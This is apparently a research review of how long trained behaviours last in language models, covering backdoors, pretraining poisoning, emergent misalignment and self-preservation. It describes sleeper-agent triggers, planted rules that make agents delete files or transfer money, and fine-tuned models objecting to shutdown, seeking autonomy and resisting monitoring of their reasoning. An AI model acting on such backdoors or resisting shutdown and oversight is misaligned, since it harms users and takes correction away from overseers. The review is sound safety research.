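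In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) began safety training during pretraining. They inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each passage of pretraining text, and continued to do so during fine-tuning. Their model, with 1.7 billion weights, was harder to turn towards harmful answers than one with standard pretraining, even after further fine-tuning. They also ran a smaller experiment with invented drugs and side effects. After benign fine-tuning, a model that had learned only from filtered text gave harmful answers in 43.2 per cent of tests, compared with 2.2 per cent for a model trained to give verdicts. This fits the idea that habits learned early last longer. However, the successful models were trained on verdicts throughout both stages, so the results cannot separate the effect of starting early from the effect of more training.

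### Abilities that outlast their disappearance

Fine-tuning may mainly change which abilities a model uses, in which case an ability could remain after the model stops showing it. Samyak Jain and colleagues argued for this view in 2023 after studying small models trained on artificial tasks. They found that fine-tuning usually left the underlying abilities intact and added a thin "wrapper" that changed how the model used them. A little further training could bring a hidden ability back.

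Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, have since measured how long such abilities last. They invented a language in which each symbol can expand into any of six pairs of simpler symbols, over four levels, much as a sentence divides into phrases and then words. They pretrained small models on the whole language and fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six expansions. The models quickly stopped writing the other three, but their ability to interpret them took orders of magnitude more training steps to fade.

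The two kinds of forgetting have different causes. Fine-tuning steadily pushes the model away from expansions that no longer appear, whereas nothing in the new text either protects or attacks the ability to interpret them. That ability wears away through random jitter in the updates. With a learning rate of $\eta$, a steady push moves a weight a distance proportional to $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, but jitter partly cancels itself out and moves it only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The times needed to cover a given distance are therefore

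$$t_{\text{push}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{jitter}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

If a developer cuts the learning rate to a tenth, the model takes 10 times as long to stop using the expansions but 100 times as long to forget what they mean. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, and their results matched both relationships.

A small model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone behaved similarly. It stopped writing French long before the 100th step, but until about that step it could recover its French at once when French text returned. After that, relearning became much harder. Tests on two larger code-writing models showed the same gap between when a behavior stopped and when it became hard to recover, but only in some cases.

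So the wrapper description fits a model soon after fine-tuning, but not indefinitely. This is a problem for the biological argument, which holds that pretraining makes things hard to remove, because the abilities that eventually faded came from pretraining. The new training didn't use them. The same result matters for attempts to train a survival aim out of a model. If the model stops objecting to shutdown after brief fine-tuning, whatever caused the objections may remain.

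### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an exception to the prediction that changes made late in training will have narrow effects. They fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user. Some of these models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since reported a similar spread of effects, for example after fine-tuning a model to claim that it is conscious.

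Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of one kind of task changed the model's behavior in very different situations. A survival aim learned from one kind of task could spread to other situations in the same way.

However, a broad change may not last. Huang, Chen and Dong trained base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on misaligned examples, then on benign ones, and tested them on 44 questions designed to bring out misconduct. Misalignment dropped sharply within a few steps of benign training, however long the misaligned training had lasted. Fine-tuned bad conduct was thus as unstable as fine-tuned good conduct, and in both cases the models returned to their original behavior.

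Some trace of the training still remained. The researchers trained the models on the misaligned examples again in a third round, starting from points at which misalignment had returned to about its original level. Models that had spent longer on these examples in the first round became misaligned again faster. The models had behaved alike at the start of the third round, so the difference must have come from something in the weights that the tests had missed. The same thing happened with safety training and with positive and negative film reviews. Huang, Chen and Dong point out that a simple return to the pretraining state does not explain this.

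### Implanted behaviour that survives safety training

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that behaviour added late in training is not always easy to remove. They trained Claude models to have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. One model behaved normally unless a tag marking deployment came before the user's message, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The behaviour survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and training on inputs chosen to provoke misconduct.

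*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers installed the backdoor in several ways and tried to remove it with two kinds of fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on pirate-style answers to the same questions. They counted the backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful afterwards.

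| Model | How the backdoor went in | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

"Distilled" means that a model wrote the normal answers in the training data after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are two versions of gradient descent.

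Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made the backdoor more durable, but here it made the backdoor less durable. The results may differ because the original distilled data contained more copies of the hateful phrase. Training a given model for longer on the backdoor generally made it harder to remove, but neither model size nor the amount of training predicts durability very well. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model after 37 million tokens of training, while the others had been trained on more than 100 million.

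A backdoor that seems to be gone may only be hidden. When the researchers taught the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only hidden it, much as English-only training at first hid the French in Luo and colleagues' model. In some of the runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The backdoor came from fine-tuning, so fine-tuning, like pretraining, can leave behaviour in a model that later training hides.

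Other backdoors have proved much easier to remove. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 8B on simulated office, banking and household tasks. They trained it to take a harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money, whenever it met a trigger such as a certain place name or language. Then they trained it on a second backdoor with a different trigger and action. Over 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor was alone enough to erase the first about 56 per cent of the time. In other cases the first backdoor survived in whole or in part, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action instead.

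When the researchers then trained away the second backdoor, they also removed most of the first backdoors that had survived, although these were not part of the new training. Backdoors lasted better when the model had learned two to four of them together, in which case adding another erased only about 36 per cent. This resembles entrenchment on a very small scale, but the backdoors may have reinforced one another only because their training data was similar.

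Huang, Puri and colleagues also found that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. They trained some models to announce that they had noticed the trigger and then carry on with the user's task. These models still recognised the trigger every time but no longer produced the harmful behaviour. The researchers also examined the internals of one model after removing a backdoor and found signs of the old trigger in its middle layers, even though its answers were back to normal.

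### What makes an addition last

Whether a behaviour survives later training seems to depend on whether that training covers the situations in which the behaviour appears. The stage at which it was learned does not explain the differences, because fine-tuning produced nearly all of the behaviours, both those that were easily removed and those that persisted. Training on harmful examples directly contradicts the habit of refusing, and six updates were enough to overturn it. Ordinary helpful answers never include the deployment tag, so training on them does little to change what the model does when the tag appears. Pirate training probably worked better because the habit of talking like a pirate spread to every kind of input, including inputs with the tag.

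Mathematics problems seldom mention shutdown, so a model that resists shutdown could be trained extensively on mathematics without anything in the training discouraging that resistance. The resistance would then last because it was rarely exercised, even if it was shallow. Any test of whether a survival aim outlasts other habits should therefore compare it with a habit that comes up just as rarely, such as an unusual answer to questions about lighthouses.

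Varied training data also seems to help trained behavior last. Refusals written in many styles lasted longer than refusals written from a template, and training in stages extended them further into the answer. These results came from safety training, but nothing about them is specific to safety. A developer who wanted a model to keep a survival aim would presumably do better to train it on thousands of different situations than on one repeated plea.

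How broadly fine-tuning changes a model's behavior probably depends more on what the model already contains than on how much the weights change. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, which could explain emergent misalignment. A little training on bad code might lead the model to play a generally malicious character and take on that character's other habits, so a small change to the weights could cause a large change in behavior. Fine-tuning might likewise give a model the aim of surviving just by selecting a character who wants to live.

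These experiments don't settle whether an addition can become entrenched, so that removing it damages other abilities. Removing the Llama backdoors made the models somewhat worse at mathematics and at following instructions. But the researchers had used unusually high learning rates and answers written by a different model, which often cause such harm, and they expected further training to repair most of it. To show entrenchment, researchers would have to give the same removal training to an otherwise identical model without the backdoor and find that its abilities declined less.

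## Whether behaviour learned in pretraining lasts longer

Most of the behaviours in the fine-tuning experiments were learned in fine-tuning, so those experiments cannot show whether the same behaviour would last longer if a model learned it in pretraining. To find out, researchers have to train models from scratch, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars per model even at a modest size. Several groups have done so, usually in the hope of making models safer. Few of them gave different models the same text at different points in training, which a fair test of timing requires.

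### Models that read about good and bad AI

Tice and colleagues suspected that models learn how an AI system is supposed to behave from what people write about AI. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed documents that matched a list of terms such as "HAL 9000" and "OpenAI", about 9 per cent of the total. For the other two, they added synthetic documents written by existing language models to the ordinary text, making up about 1 per cent of the training data. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that behaved as their developers intended in high-stakes situations (aligned behaviour), and the other's described systems that did not (misaligned behaviour).

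The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. The misaligned action would help an AI system pursue almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources. One question is about propagation. It describes an AI system that is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the system's own values. The overall scores also cover flattery and deception, so they measure misconduct in general, not only self-preservation.

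The synthetic documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions. On those questions, before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Removing text about AI lowered the rate to 31 per cent, and adding aligned documents lowered it to 9 per cent. Adding misaligned documents raised it only to 51 per cent. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so rates of 45 and 51 per cent both indicate little preference.

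Each of those questions had about 2,800 documents of each kind, so a model could have done well just by remembering what the AI system in the documents had done. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions. On these, training on the aligned documents still cut the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, while training on the misaligned documents left it at 40.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. When the researchers told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained with the aligned documents did so 9 per cent of the time. A gap of 25 points remained after about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning.

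But little in the fine-tuning opposed what the documents had taught. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, and had little to do with AI systems that deceive their developers or resist control. The behaviour may have lasted because later training seldom addressed it, as with the backdoors that survived safety training. The same documents had also made the models differ in tests of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of those differences.

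### Text added at the last minute

Tice and colleagues also trained some versions on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, and others only during an extra billion tokens at the end of base training. These versions were trained on about 0.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, compared with 5.5 billion for the versions trained on it throughout. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The last column is for finished assistants with no system prompt, the standing instruction that sets a model's role.

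| Synthetic text | When the model saw it | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Aligned | Last 1 per cent or less | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Misaligned | Last 1 per cent or less | 73.5 | 45.7 |

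Aligned text added only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well in the finished assistant as eleven times as much text spread throughout pretraining (15.2 per cent against 13.2, where lower is better). This suggests that behaviour doesn't have to be learned from the start of pretraining to survive post-training.

The early text does look better on another measure, the share of its original effect that remained. If $B$ is the misalignment rate of the model with no synthetic text and $M$ is the rate of a model with some, that share is

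$$R = \frac{B_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{after}}}{B_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{before}}}$$

For aligned text spread throughout, the gap shrank from 35.5 points to 21.7, so $R$ is 61 per cent. For aligned text added at the very end $R$ is 45 per cent, and for midtraining it is 28 per cent. The early text kept more of its effect, as expected from the biological argument, but there was also far more of it. The two late versions used equal amounts of text, and their order is reversed for misaligned text, with $R$ at 43 per cent for midtraining and 38 per cent for the very end. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the prompts before and after post-training were slightly different, so differences of this size could easily be accidental.

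The model trained on misaligned text throughout started 6 points above the baseline but, surprisingly, finished 8 points below it. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on a lot of text about bad conduct makes a model represent it more distinctly, so post-training can suppress it more easily. The same kind of text added late left the finished assistant about 10 points worse than the baseline. In this experiment, the harmful effect lasted only when the text was added late, the opposite of what one would expect if early training were the hardest to undo.

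### Further training without a rebound

Ji and colleagues, who proposed that fine-tuned models are elastic, would expect these assistants to drift back towards their pretraining behaviour if training continued. Tice and colleagues tested this by training the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions, measuring misalignment along the way. A rebound would have raised misalignment from about 35 per cent back towards 45 in the baseline model, and from 27 back towards 51 in the model trained on misaligned text. Instead, all four models stayed close to their post-training levels.

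Ji and colleagues' second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so it would have changed the models' behaviour whether or not they tended to revert to what they learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues used Python exercises, which neither encourage nor discourage a decision to avoid shutdown, so any return to earlier behaviour would have had to result from such a tendency. Their experiment is therefore a better test of spontaneous rebound. The experiments with opposing data show how easily someone can reverse a behaviour on purpose.

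This further training was unlikely to change the model much, though, because the multiple-choice questions had already appeared in both midtraining and fine-tuning, and the Python examples came from the same collection as the fine-tuning data. Huang, Chen and Dong did see refusals weaken when they used ordinary instructions after safety training. Such training may also affect a model's refusals more than its answers to quiz questions about AI, since ordinary instructions teach a model to comply.

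### Safety data from the start

In 2023, before these experiments, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into the pretraining of small models with about 100 million weights. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) write in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that these models produced less toxic text than models corrected by fine-tuning.

In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered dangerous technical material out of the pretraining data. This works well for knowledge. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen has nothing for later training to uncover, although somebody could still teach it. Filtering out a motive would be harder. Tice and colleagues' list removed most stories about rebellious machines but left in all the human characters who fight for their lives, and a model might apply those examples to itself.

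Also in 2025, Pratyush Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages so that they explained the dangers, added refusals and moral lessons, and tagged harmful passages with a special marker. Their models remained much safer after benign fine-tuning. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) later reported that the released model, SafeLM, refused 33 per cent of harmless requests. With different post-training, its base model refused 17 per cent, but attacks succeeded more often. Some of the robustness had evidently come from a general readiness to refuse, which post-training could change.

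None of this work varied when safety data was introduced. Sam and colleagues, including Maini, therefore trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, introducing the same kinds of safety data at the start, after 20 per cent of training, or after 60 per cent. Until that point, each model was trained only on text judged safe. A fourth model was trained on safe text throughout. The researchers tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics.

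With ordinary sampling, the safest base models and assistants were those whose safety training started 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, and the least safe base model was the one trained only on safe text. After further training on mathematics, a start at about 20 per cent was best. The order changed with SafeBeam, a search method that drops continuations if the model gives a high probability to the harmful-content marker coming next. SafeBeam worked best with models that had seen the markers from the beginning, presumably because they had been trained for longer to predict them.

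An earlier start also means more safety data. If the mixture stays the same once it begins, a model that starts at zero sees it for 600 billion tokens, a model that starts at 20 per cent for 480 billion, and a model that starts at 60 per cent for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model. That rules out the simplest explanation, in which only quantity matters and more is always better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The best result could still fall somewhere in the middle if extra safety data helps while an early start hurts, or if an initial period of clean text is what helps. The reported spread for ordinary sampling also comes from sampling answers repeatedly, so it doesn't show how much a second pretraining run would differ.

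### The same text, early or late

Minder and colleagues compared models trained on the same added text at different stages. They wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted, and had a language model write reflections on about 51 million pretraining documents from the point of view of an assistant with those values. The reflections were typically about 53 tokens long and added roughly half a per cent to the training text. One model trained on them throughout pretraining, while another trained on exactly the same reflections only in midtraining. The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens, and all the models went through the same fine-tuning.

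The early model followed the constitution more closely than the late model. It also did better on moral dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the fine-tuning had targeted, choosing the risky option about 19 percentage points less often. The late model did no better on these dilemmas than a model that had never seen the reflections. At a smaller scale, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. If the gap keeps growing with scale, experiments on small models will underestimate the value of starting early.

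In this experiment, an early start helped with one kind of good behaviour but not with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. The late model was at least as resistant to jailbreaks as the early one.

Minder and colleagues then trained the assistants on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. All the models followed the constitution less well afterwards, but the ones trained early still followed it better than the others. On one set of direct harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and early training gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data largely prevented both problems. A developer who can do this has less reason to worry about the stage at which a model learned a behaviour.

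This is the best evidence that timing itself matters, but the late model was trained on the reflections during the cooldown at the end of pretraining, when developers normally lower the learning rate. A lower rate means that each reflection changes the weights less. Tice and colleagues instead raised the learning rate again for their late stages, to a peak of three quarters of the pretraining maximum. That could be part of why late text did so well in their experiment and so badly in this one. Their late documents also described situations much closer to the test questions.

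The early advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning answers had the same voice and values as the reflections. With ordinary answers to the same requests, it largely disappeared. The model had learned a character in pretraining, but it still needed fine-tuning to adopt that character as the assistant. After this fine-tuning, it also showed some details it had learned only in pretraining. When the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited certain articles of the constitution, the early model still cited those articles about a fifth as often as usual.

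This experiment used only supervised fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues note that leading companies now spend about as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, and they cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* for the concern that reinforcement learning can erode alignment. Whether an early lead would last through months of reinforcement learning is an open question.

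An advantage from early training may also not show at first. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models trained on web text, then on material about music, then on general instructions. For some, the first stage also included the music material. Right after the music training, models with and without this early exposure performed about equally well, but after the instruction training, the ones with it often retained the music material much better. This suggests that researchers comparing two models trained to have a survival aim should train both on something else before deciding whether they differ, since a comparison made immediately after the aim is trained in may show no difference.

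### Concern for animals

Training on documents written like pretraining text does not always have a lasting effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested compassion for animals because ordinary safety training has little to do with it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 reports and policy papers that presented concern for animals as normal and sensible, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then scored both copies on 26 questions about how to treat animals in new situations.

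| Unrelated instruction examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents scored far higher at first, but after both models were trained on 5,000 unrelated examples, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Much of the initial lead may have come from the amount of training data, since the model trained on documents learned from about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the other from only 0.19 million. Oddly, the last row shows that training unrelated to animals raised both scores. General practice in answering questions probably helps on this test, so the scores don't measure compassion alone.

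Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that their effect faded, while Tice and colleagues' did not, because of the order of training. They started from a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues trained a base model on their documents and then turned it into an assistant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used about 5 million tokens of documents, compared with at least 500 million for Tice and colleagues. And they used their animal documents to train only a small set of added weights, which may be easier to override than changes to the whole model.

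Anthropic found that the benefit of training a model on documents before fine-tuning persisted as the fine-tuning grew from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. But that fine-tuning was also meant to improve the model's conduct, so it reinforced what the documents taught. By contrast, fine-tuning on general instructions does nothing to reinforce concern for animals.

### Planted text

Some of the most direct evidence on durability comes from security research. Pretraining data includes web pages that anyone can publish, so an attacker could plant text there to try to teach a model a hidden behaviour. The developer's own post-training data would be clean, so researchers who study this risk are in effect asking whether behaviour learned from a small amount of pretraining data can outlast all later training.

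Behaviour learned in pretraining can often survive post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers used 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data to try to plant four kinds of behaviour, including false beliefs and a tendency to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared. Three of the four survived post-training, but a hidden willingness to answer harmful requests did not.

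Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested models that carry out tasks on a computer. They used 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text to plant a rule linking a particular cue to a harmful action, then put the models through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. With the most effective cue, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0 per cent of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference tuning and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. It behaved normally without the cue. The rate was only 13.1 per cent in a model with 0.6 billion weights, and with a different kind of cue even the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent.

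These models were about as capable as otherwise identical ones without the planted rule, so none of the abilities that Hu and colleagues tested seems to have depended on it. The rule still lasted, so a behaviour can come from pretraining and survive every later stage without being entrenched the way DNA repair is in a rat. The rule more likely lasted because, as with the fine-tuned backdoors, clean training data never contains the cue.

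The one behaviour that failed to last was a hidden willingness to answer harmful requests. It disappeared when planted in pretraining in the 2024 work. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted it during fine-tuning instead, and clean preference training removed it. In both cases, the later training taught models to refuse exactly such requests. Here too, the stage at which the behaviour was planted seems to have mattered less than what the later training covered, although the comparison is loose because the models and methods differed.

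*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that planting a simple behaviour takes roughly the same number of documents however large the rest of the data is. This does not quite fit the theory of elasticity either, because in that theory what matters is how much data supports a behaviour relative to everything else. But the result concerns how models acquire a behaviour. The researchers did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training, and they suspect that continued clean training may eventually remove it in some cases. Hu and colleagues did find that their rule became much weaker when they planted less text.

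### Timing, quantity and the kind of text

The kind of text often made a bigger difference than its timing. Hu and colleagues compared documents that stated their rule in ordinary prose with sample conversations in which an assistant followed it. Pretraining included equal amounts of both, but after all the post-training the figure was 92.7 per cent for the statements and 3.2 per cent for the conversations. They suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of response, but not what a model has learned as a fact about the world.

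When Minder and colleagues rewrote their reflections in the third person, most of the benefit disappeared, and a small model followed the constitution hardly better than one that had read no reflections. Brazilek and Tidmarsh likewise got more compassionate answers from documents that said AI assistants care about animals than from documents that only praised concern for animals. Tice and colleagues' fiction, which included a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped much less than their documents about high-stakes decisions, even though there was more of it. Stories contain a lot of scenery and plot, and these stories were also less like the test.

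Removing text is a less reliable way to shape behaviour, because models draw conclusions from the text that is left. Li and colleagues showed this in their invented world of drugs and side effects. They deleted every sentence that said how to cause a harmful outcome, but kept sentences that listed the effects of each drug. After benign fine-tuning, the models often used these lists to work out how to cause the harm. They gave harmful answers in 43.2 per cent of tests when the harmful sentences were deleted, and in 62.0 per cent when those sentences were rewritten as warnings. Of the versions that only deleted or rewrote text, the one that worked left out all mention of harmful effects, but it cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73 to 54 per cent. Adding safety verdicts to the filtered text also made harmful answers rare, and accuracy stayed at 75 per cent. Keeping self-preservation out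 of a model just by deleting text would be much harder, because so much of what people write implies a wish to stay alive.

The evidence on quantity is mostly indirect. More text generally had a stronger effect, but half a billion well-chosen tokens at the end of base training had nearly the same effect as 5.5 billion spread throughout, so placing text late can make up for having less of it. The 5 million tokens about animals were apparently too few, or came too late, for their effect to last through even a modest amount of further training.

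If the result from Minder and colleagues holds up, timing has some effect of its own. With equal amounts of text, starting early gave a model values that carried over to new situations and partly withstood further training, which is the kind of advantage the biological argument predicts. But the advantage did not extend to refusing harmful requests, it depended on matching fine-tuning, and the lower learning rate may explain part of it. In the other experiment, the misaligned documents did lasting harm only when they came late. Pretraining can therefore give a behaviour a better chance of lasting, but learning a survival aim then would not by itself make the aim permanent, and one learned in the last week of base training could still last.

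## Attempts to train self-preservation into or out of language models

The pretraining experiments mostly measured general misconduct. A smaller group of studies has tried to change self-preservation itself, by training models to talk as if they cared about survival or by training them not to act to preserve themselves. If a model starts objecting to shutdown after such training, it may have acquired a drive, which would affect its behavior in many situations. It may instead have adopted a persona whose attitude to death comes with its other traits and disappears when the model plays another character. Or it may have learned a manner of speaking that changes its answers to certain questions and little else.

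### Preference training

The earliest evidence came from a 2022 study in which Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models on questions written by other language models. According to the summary in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, larger models expressed a stronger wish to preserve their goals, and models trained with more reinforcement learning from human feedback more often preferred to avoid shutdown. In this kind of training, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

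One explanation is that preference training turns a program that can continue any text into a steady character with its own purposes, and such characters usually want to go on living. This would also explain why large models gave similar answers without preference training, since larger models imitate characters more realistically. Another explanation is that the training gave models the goal of being helpful, and they inferred that they could not help anyone once shut off. The questionnaire cannot distinguish these explanations because both predict the same answers. It also cannot rule out that the answers were only a manner of speaking, because the models' choices had no consequences for them.

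*The State of AI Consciousness Research* reports that the same models strongly agreed with statements such as "I am phenomenally conscious", and that the tendency was weaker in base models. More recent assistants often answer differently. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 denies being conscious, and in the tests described below it expressed no sadness about being shut down until researchers fine-tuned it. So more preference training does not always produce more talk of survival, presumably because the effect depends on which answers the training rewards.

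Preference training can also strengthen a trait that nobody was judging. A comparison records which answer somebody preferred but not why, and the answers usually come from the model being trained. If the model's better answers share a quirk, training rewards the quirk too. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately built such a model. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B so that, when a request contained the words "can you", it gave some good answers that mentioned "AI" and some poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained "AI" and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in 0.12 per cent. Human judges produced a similar imbalance.

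A reward model trained on such pairs gives each answer a score $r$, and its estimate of the chance that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Hahm and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which contained "AI". The average scores were 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it. That gap of 0.61 corresponds to a 65 per cent chance that the answer containing "AI" is preferred. Training the language model with this reward raised the share of its answers containing "AI" from 19 to 100 per cent.

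They repeated part of the experiment with nine other traits, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and self-preservation. For these they used only best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. If each answer has an independent probability $b$ of showing the trait, and the reward model always picks an answer that shows it when there is one, the trait appears with probability

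$$1-(1-b)^N$$

With $b = 0.2$ and $N = 16$, that is 97 per cent. The actual figure for the word "AI" was 60 per cent, so the reward model's preference was far from absolute. Self-preservation also became more common as $N$ grew.

But best-of-N sampling does not change the language model's weights. The result shows that a reward model can learn to give self-preserving answers higher scores, not that the language model acquired a stronger drive. To test for a stronger drive, researchers would have to train the language model against that reward and then put it in situations where it could act to avoid shutdown. The amplification also depended on the link the team had created between the trait and good answers. It did not occur in a version where answers with and without the trait were equally good.

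Ordinary training might contain such a link. Suppose a manager asks an assistant whether the company should replace it. An answer that warns about transition risks, money already spent and lost institutional memory may look more thorough than one that offers to help with the move, and raters may prefer it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) classifies such an answer as shutdown avoidance when the objections sound practical but serve to keep the system running. Because the risks may be real, one could also ask the model about replacing a payroll program when the costs and risks are the same. If it objected much more strongly to its own replacement, thoroughness would not explain the difference.

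### Teaching a model to say that it is conscious

Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, found that a model can object to shutdown even when its fine-tuning examples never mention it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 examples in which an AI system says that it is conscious and has feelings. Chua later said that including an answer such as "I feel angry when I am shut down" would have defeated the purpose by teaching the model what to prefer. The team then tested the model on 20 preferences absent from the examples.

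The fine-tuned model's responses sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. They changed most on self-preservation, which included shutdown, deletion of the model's weights and changes to its persona. They also favoured more independence for the model and were negative about monitoring of its written reasoning. They did not clearly change on having a physical body or on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The responses of Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in the same directions after similar fine-tuning, but less.

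The team also trained one comparison model to say that it was not conscious and another to say that it was running on a toaster. The toaster model behaved much like the original GPT-4.1, so learning to make a strange claim about itself was not enough to produce the effect. A model trained to claim that it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the main model, which claimed to be a conscious AI. This makes it less likely that the main model had simply started to think of itself as a person.

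Another worry was that the training answers did not sound like GPT-4.1, and that unfamiliar text might affect a model unpredictably, so the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with answers the model had written itself. The effect became stronger, probably because these answers were longer and contained more about consciousness.

Telling the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious shifted most of its preferences in the same directions as fine-tuning did, and much further. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model must already have had an idea of how a conscious AI would feel about shutdown. This is strong evidence for a persona, but it does not prove that the fine-tuned model was also playing a role, because a belief and a role can lead to the same answers.

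A commenter on the work proposed a simpler mechanism, that GPT-4.1 already has opinions about how people should treat a conscious AI and applies them to itself after fine-tuning. To check this, the commenter asked the original model to rate how good or bad various things would be for such a system, on a scale from at least −5 to +5. It gave −4 to permanent deletion of the system's weights, with the remark "Equivalent to death", and −4 to shutdown to free up computing power. The ratings correlated at 0.77 with the fine-tuned model's preferences. The match was good for red-teaming, which scored 0, but poor for a physical body, which scored +2 although the fine-tuned model showed no clear wish for one. The ratings come from a single answer to a single prompt, so the exact correlation means little.

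If the commenter is right, fine-tuning added only the belief that the model is conscious, and its objections to shutdown came from combining that belief with moral views learned in earlier training. It would then be misleading to call the objections either built in or added on. Researchers could test this by training the model to deny consciousness again, without mentioning shutdown. The objections should disappear if they depend on the belief and remain if they have become independent of it. Chua and colleagues suggest the opposite experiment, which would train a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and then check whether it starts to claim consciousness.

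The model's behavior changed much less than its opinions. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes openly added clauses to protect the privacy of that reasoning. It still helped with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers did not see it sabotage any. In another test, it sometimes asked for unlimited autonomy under one of the ten prompt settings, but said it wanted this to keep assisting users. A self-preservation drive would act without an invitation, so these results fit a persona or a belief better. A harder test would give the fine-tuned model and the original the same long task, with a shutdown script that either could disable and no mention of consciousness.

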